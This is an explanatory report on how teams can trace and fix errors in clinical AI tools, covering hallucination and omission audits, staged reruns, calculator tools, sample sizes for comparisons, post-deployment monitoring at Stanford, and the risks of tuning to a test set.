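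The next step is to sort the real errors by type and by possible harm. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes CREOLA, a platform for doing this with visit notes written by AI. Two doctors compare each note with the consultation transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settles disagreements. The doctors divide hallucinations into four types: inventing something, denying something that was said, stating a cause that nobody mentioned, and mixing up unrelated topics. They also mark relevant statements that the note omits. An error is major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

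Across 450 notes, the doctors found 191 sentences with hallucinations, of which 84 (44%) were major. They also found 1,712 omissions, of which 286 (17%) were major. Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination is more likely than an omission to be major. But there were over three times as many major omissions, so a developer who worked only on hallucinations would have left most of the major errors in place.

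The types of error can also suggest a cause. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports 19 hallucinations in summaries from a Japanese hospital. Twelve presented old information as current, such as an early measurement of how much help a patient needed. Six were invented, and one stated a false cause. Five of the outdated statements and five of the inventions were major. The outdated statements may occur because a chart, unlike a single consultation, contains the same measurement from many dates, so the first repair to try is to have ordinary software fill in the latest value.

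### Rerunning the cases with one stage corrected

A team can find the cause more directly by correcting one stage of the process by hand and rerunning the same cases. In this invented example, each row keeps the corrections from the rows above it.

| What the team changes | Summaries that leave out the reaction, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 |
| Adds records that the tool couldn't open | 34 |
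| Makes sure the right note reaches the model | 12 |
| Tells the model to list every drug reaction | 5 |

Of the 40 omissions, six come from data access, 22 from retrieval (the choice of notes), seven from instructions, and five from the model itself. Most of the summaries become accurate once someone supplies the right note, so the main fault is in retrieval. A better writing model could have fixed at most 12 omissions, because the note never reached the model in the other 28. This check would be especially useful for a tool like Epic's, which used an average of 5.8% of the available notes.

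The team should add the missing note to the ones the tool had already chosen. Giving the model only the missing note would make its task easier than it is in practice, which would make retrieval look like a bigger problem than it is. The team should also run the unchanged tool several times, since its summaries may vary between runs even without a repair.

Wang and colleagues did something similar for medical calculations, where a model can choose the wrong formula, take the wrong values from the patient's description or make an arithmetic mistake. When a judge model marked each step separately, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%, partly because some right answers had come from faulty steps and partly because the new marking allowed much less rounding than the original 5% margin.

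The team then tried two repairs. One looked up the formula in a library and gave it to the model. The other had the model write a short program, which a computer ran to get the answer. The table shows how many errors a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, made on the 940 remaining cases. One case can contain several errors.

| Type of error | No repair | Formula supplied | Program used | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
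| Wrong formula | 757 | 211 | 776 | 170 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 318 | 91 | 74 |
| Wrong value taken from the description | 301 | 213 | 416 | 237 |
| Misjudged clinical meaning | 305 | 238 | 318 | 223 |

Each repair mainly reduced the errors it was meant to fix. Supplying formulas cut formula errors by 72%, and running a program cut arithmetic errors by 79%. Neither did much to reduce errors in reading the description, and errors in the values rose when the model wrote programs without being given the formula. With both repairs, accuracy rose from 8% to 70% on questions that use an equation. It rose only from 7% to 31% on questions that award points for findings such as a past stroke, probably because these questions depend more on interpreting the description.

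GPT-4o did better on the points-based questions with a single worked example (62%) than with both repairs (51%). The example showed how to reason from a patient's notes to a score, which a formula alone doesn't show.

Small changes in these counts mean little because the judge's labels are imperfect. In a check of 46 questions, its error-type labels overlapped with experts' labels by 73% to 90%, depending on the type.

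### Which repair fits which cause

| Where the fault is | How to recognise it | Repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | The fact is missing from everything the tool can open | Connect the missing source |
| Retrieval | The error disappears when someone adds the right note | Change how the tool searches, or let it read more |
| Instructions | The error disappears when the request spells out what the user needs | Rewrite the standing instructions |
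| Arithmetic | The formula and values are right but the result is wrong | Use a calculator or ordinary software |
| The model | The error remains with the right notes and clear instructions | Train the model further or choose another |
| Screen design | The output is right but users miss or misread it | Change the wording, layout or timing |

ChatEHR needed a repair to its data access. Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) explains that the tool first used a reporting database that the hospital updated once a night. Clinicians needed the day's results, which no change to the model could have supplied. The developers tried adding live messages to the nightly data, found the combination hard to maintain, and switched to a standard for retrieving current records directly. They give no error rates from before and after the change, so the size of the improvement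 is unknown.

A fault in the screen design won't show up in any of these reruns, because the text is already correct. The team has to repeat a test with users. For example, it could show doctors a summary with a clearer label for the date range and count how many still misread the range.

### Prompt changes tested with CREOLA

Asgari and colleagues used CREOLA to compare versions of a note-writing tool built on GPT-4. Each version wrote notes for 25 mock primary care consultations. The versions in the first two rows below start from the same prompt.

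| Change | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New template and stricter style rules | 4 → 1 (major only) | 24 → 10 | 114 → 74 |
| A list of facts extracted before writing | 4 → 25 (major only) | 24 → 47 | 114 → 188 |
| Style rules and fixed headings for structured notes | 4 → 3 (all) | 61 → 0 | 130 → 54 |

The new rules addressed particular omissions. For example, they required the model to state whether the patient had any drug allergies and to note when important symptoms were absent. The fall from 61 major omissions to none is far too large to be chance, but the fall from four major hallucinations to one could easily be.

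The team aimed to change one thing at a time, but the first row combines a new template with several new style rules, and the third covers a series of revisions. The results therefore show that the final prompts were better, but not which instructions improved them. A developer who wants a shorter prompt would have to remove the instructions one by one and retest.

Extracting the facts first made every kind of error more common, even though it sounds like a sensible way to improve accuracy. The second step worked from the extracted facts, so it probably couldn't recover details that the first step had dropped or distorted. Testing the change on mock consultations kept the worse version away from patients.

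Extra steps can help in other settings. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* tested a stroke tool that splits work among several AI agents. Its average hallucination rate was 20.6%, compared with 33.6% for a single model, and its omission rate was 24.5%, compared with 38.5%. But *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) found only modest gains from the agent systems it tested, which used more than ten times as much text and took more than twice as long. A team should measure the delay as well as the errors, especially when the doctor has only a few minutes.

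The CREOLA evidence comes only from the developer. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the starting prompts, and senior clinicians on the company's team settled disagreements between the doctors. Asgari and colleagues say their best versions made fewer errors than people do, but they base this on error rates from an earlier study. In their own experiment, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions.

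### Calculators for medical arithmetic

In *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations*, Goodell, Chu and colleagues (2025) first tested ChatGPT on 48 kinds of medical calculation and found wrong answers in a third of 212 trials. They then compared three repairs in 10,000 trials: looking up reference material, running code, and using a calculator built for the task. The calculators helped most, reducing wrong answers from 88% to 16% for models based on Llama and from 64% to 4.8% for those based on GPT.

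The same team built the calculators, so this finding also comes from the developers, though outsiders can easily check it because arithmetic has a right answer. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* generalizes from this finding that validated tools should do exact calculations, while language models should choose the tool and explain the result.

*Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support* (Wan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested a separate skill, choosing the right calculator. Models and people answered multiple-choice questions about which of 35 calculators suited a patient. On 100 of the questions, the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 66.0%, while two people averaged 79.5%. About half of the leading models' errors came from misunderstanding the question or the patient, and only 7.1% from not knowing the calculators, so teaching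 the models more about calculators would have fixed few of their mistakes. The models are now old, but a team can sort a current model's errors in the same way.

A faulty calculator is more dangerous than an occasional slip by a model, because it repeats the same mistake for every patient. *AgentMD* used a language model to build more than 2,000 calculators from the abstracts of medical papers. The 100 that were checked passed 91.6% of tests with known answers. That may be good enough for research, but a hospital should check each calculator before clinicians rely on it. The hospital should then test the whole task, as *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) does by having the model find the patient's data in a record and choose a calculator.

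### OpenAI's work on health answers

In June 2026, OpenAI reported large improvements in ChatGPT's answers to health questions. More than 260 physicians review example answers and identify failures, which researchers use to find where the models need work. These failures included ignoring the health system where the user lives, missing signs that someone needs urgent care, and not asking for important information. Physicians found fewer of each of these three failures in GPT-5.5 Instant's answers than in answers from older models or answers written by other physicians.

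The company also automatically monitors real conversations, most of them with the public. It says the share of health answers with at least one possible factual problem fell by 71% over two months. It doesn't give the starting rate, so this could mean a fall from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. The monitor covers factual problems but apparently not omissions, and no one outside the company has published a check of it.

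Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show how much the physicians' work helped, because OpenAI also switched to a more capable model during this period and credits both the new model and the physicians. To separate their effects, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without the physicians' feedback and compare the results.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose the current version of a summary tool leaves out an important fact in 20% of cases, and the developer hopes a repair will halve that. Two standard choices determine how many cases the test needs. Power is the chance of detecting an improvement that is really there, usually set at 80%. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of declaring a difference when the versions are equally good. With those settings, the number of cases for each version is roughly

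7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

where *p* is the old error rate and *q* is the new one. For a fall from 20% to 10%, this is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09) ÷ 0.01, or about 200.

| Fall in the error rate | Cases needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 20% to 5% | About 75 |
| 20% to 10% | About 200 |
| 20% to 15% | About 900 |
| 2% to 1% | About 2,300 |

A comparison of 25 notes, like those in the CREOLA experiments, can detect only very large changes and would usually miss a fall from 20% to 10%. CREOLA's doctors labelled 12,999 sentences from notes, but this doesn't make up for the small number of notes in each comparison. Sentences about the same patient tend to share the same problems, so they provide much less information than the same number of sentences from different patients.

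These numbers assume that each version gets different cases. Running both versions on the same cases usually takes fewer, because differences between patients no longer add noise to the comparison. If the repair corrects 12 cases in every 100 and introduces errors in two others, the error rate still falls from 20% to 10%, but about 110 cases are enough. The team should read the cases with new errors closely, since they may reveal a new kind of error.

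Marking accounts for most of the cost of testing. ChatEHR queries cost an average of $0.16 each, so running 200 would cost about $32. Asgari and colleagues paid doctors £5 for each note they checked. At that rate, having two doctors check 200 notes from each of two versions would cost £4,000, plus the fee for a senior clinician to settle disagreements. Many hospitals would have to pay more, but even several times that amount is small compared with the cost of buying and installing a tool.

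Most teams cannot label 2,300 cases for each version, so to test whether they have fixed a rare, severe error, they need extra cases chosen to provoke it.

### How ChatEHR's monitoring feeds back into tests

Once clinicians are using a tool, their work can supply new test cases. Shah and colleagues collect these cases differently for Stanford's seven automations than for ChatEHR's chat window.

Each new automation gets a fixed test set of patient records, instructions and answers that clinicians have agreed on. The team reruns the set whenever a supplier updates or withdraws the underlying model. It also occasionally extracts some of the same patients' records again and compares them with the saved versions to help locate faults. If performance drops on the saved records, the cause is probably the new model, but if it drops only on the newly extracted ones, something has changed in the data.

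Clinicians who use an automation can also say whether they agree with its output, and the team adds their judgements to the test set. They agreed with 81% of the hospice automation's suggestions that they reviewed. However, this feedback mainly covers patients the automation flagged. Someone also has to review a sample of the patients it did not flag, or the test set will contain too few patients it should have flagged but missed.

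No fixed set of tests can cover a chat window that clinicians use for 849 kinds of task. The team therefore sorts the logs by task, looks for tasks that draw many complaints, and checks a 10% sample of conversations for unsupported claims in summaries. Sorting the logs also reveals gaps in published benchmarks. Only ten of the 20 most common tasks in ChatEHR matched a task in MedHELM's list.

"Ten of 20" may understate the gap because it counts tasks rather than queries. The most common task, summarising a patient's clinical history, doesn't appear under that name in the version of MedHELM's list the team used for sorting. Nor do reviews of a patient's cancer or heart history, which were also among the top five. The list includes related tasks, such as writing synopses of clinical documents, but the sorting required an exact match, so some of the mismatch is in the wording. Still, a hospital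 that tested only the tasks on the list could easily have left out the one its clinicians use most.

Feedback from users is a weak substitute for checking a sample. About 5% of ChatEHR's users gave any, which is roughly 54 people if the figure refers to the 1,075 routine users. They also seem to miss errors when rating answers. They approved of 72.6% of the answers to requests for a clinical history, but the automatic checker found at least two unsupported claims in about half of the summaries it examined.

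Complaints are useful for finding problems. A team can turn each confirmed complaint into a test case, remove anything that identifies the patient, and write several variations so that the repair has to work for more than one chart. It should keep these cases separate from the random sample used to estimate the error rate, because otherwise the estimate would depend on how many people had complained.

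### Tuning to the test

Developers who keep revising a tool until it passes a test may end up with one that is good only at that test. Asgari and colleagues reused the same mock consultations across versions, which made the comparisons fairer, but the final prompt may be partly tailored to those 25 patients. TietAI's work on the public cases in HealthBench Professional raises the same concern.

Test results can also mislead by chance. If a team tests 20 changes that do nothing, on average one will still show a significant difference at the 5% level. A team that keeps the highest-scoring version will probably see a smaller improvement when it tries that version on new patients.

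The usual remedy is to divide the cases into two sets. Developers can study and reuse the first set freely. Someone else keeps the second set and runs it only when a version is ready for release. If the score rises from 70% to 90% on the first set but only from 70% to 75% on the second, most of the apparent improvement came from tuning to the first set.

A repair can also improve the measured task but worsen another. In one CREOLA comparison, new style rules reduced omissions but slightly increased hallucinations, most of them minor. The release test should therefore cover every task the tool performs, even if the repair concerned only one.

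### When tests go out of date

Tests can become outdated even if nobody tunes the tool to them. The right answer may change when a guideline or formula changes, as happened with some of the cases Wang and colleagues removed. The tool may also gain new sources of information. More than half of ChatEHR's sessions now use records from outside Stanford, so a test set built only from Stanford's notes would leave out material that clinicians regularly load.

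Shah and colleagues warn that clinicians may check AI output less as they get used to it, and recommend monitoring how often clinicians open the source documents. If that rate falls from 40% to 10%, a summary with the same number of errors becomes more dangerous, and the hospital may need to raise its pass mark.

The biggest change may come when AI tools begin to act inside the health record. HealthRex's *SimEHR*, a simulated record, requires an AI agent to use a mouse and keyboard, as a doctor would. The agent can fail in ways that a written test wouldn't reveal, such as leaving an order as a draft instead of signing it. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, argue that tests of such agents should cover the safety of each step and the resources used, as well as the final answer.

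Replacing all the cases at once would prevent a team from comparing new scores with old ones. The team can keep part of the set fixed and regularly replace the rest with cases chosen from recent logs. It should also run the old version of the tool on the new cases. Suppose the old version scored 82% on last year's test and 74% on this year's, while the new version scores 80% on this year's. The new version is better, and the test has become harder. Without the 74% score, the tool would seem to have become slightly worse.
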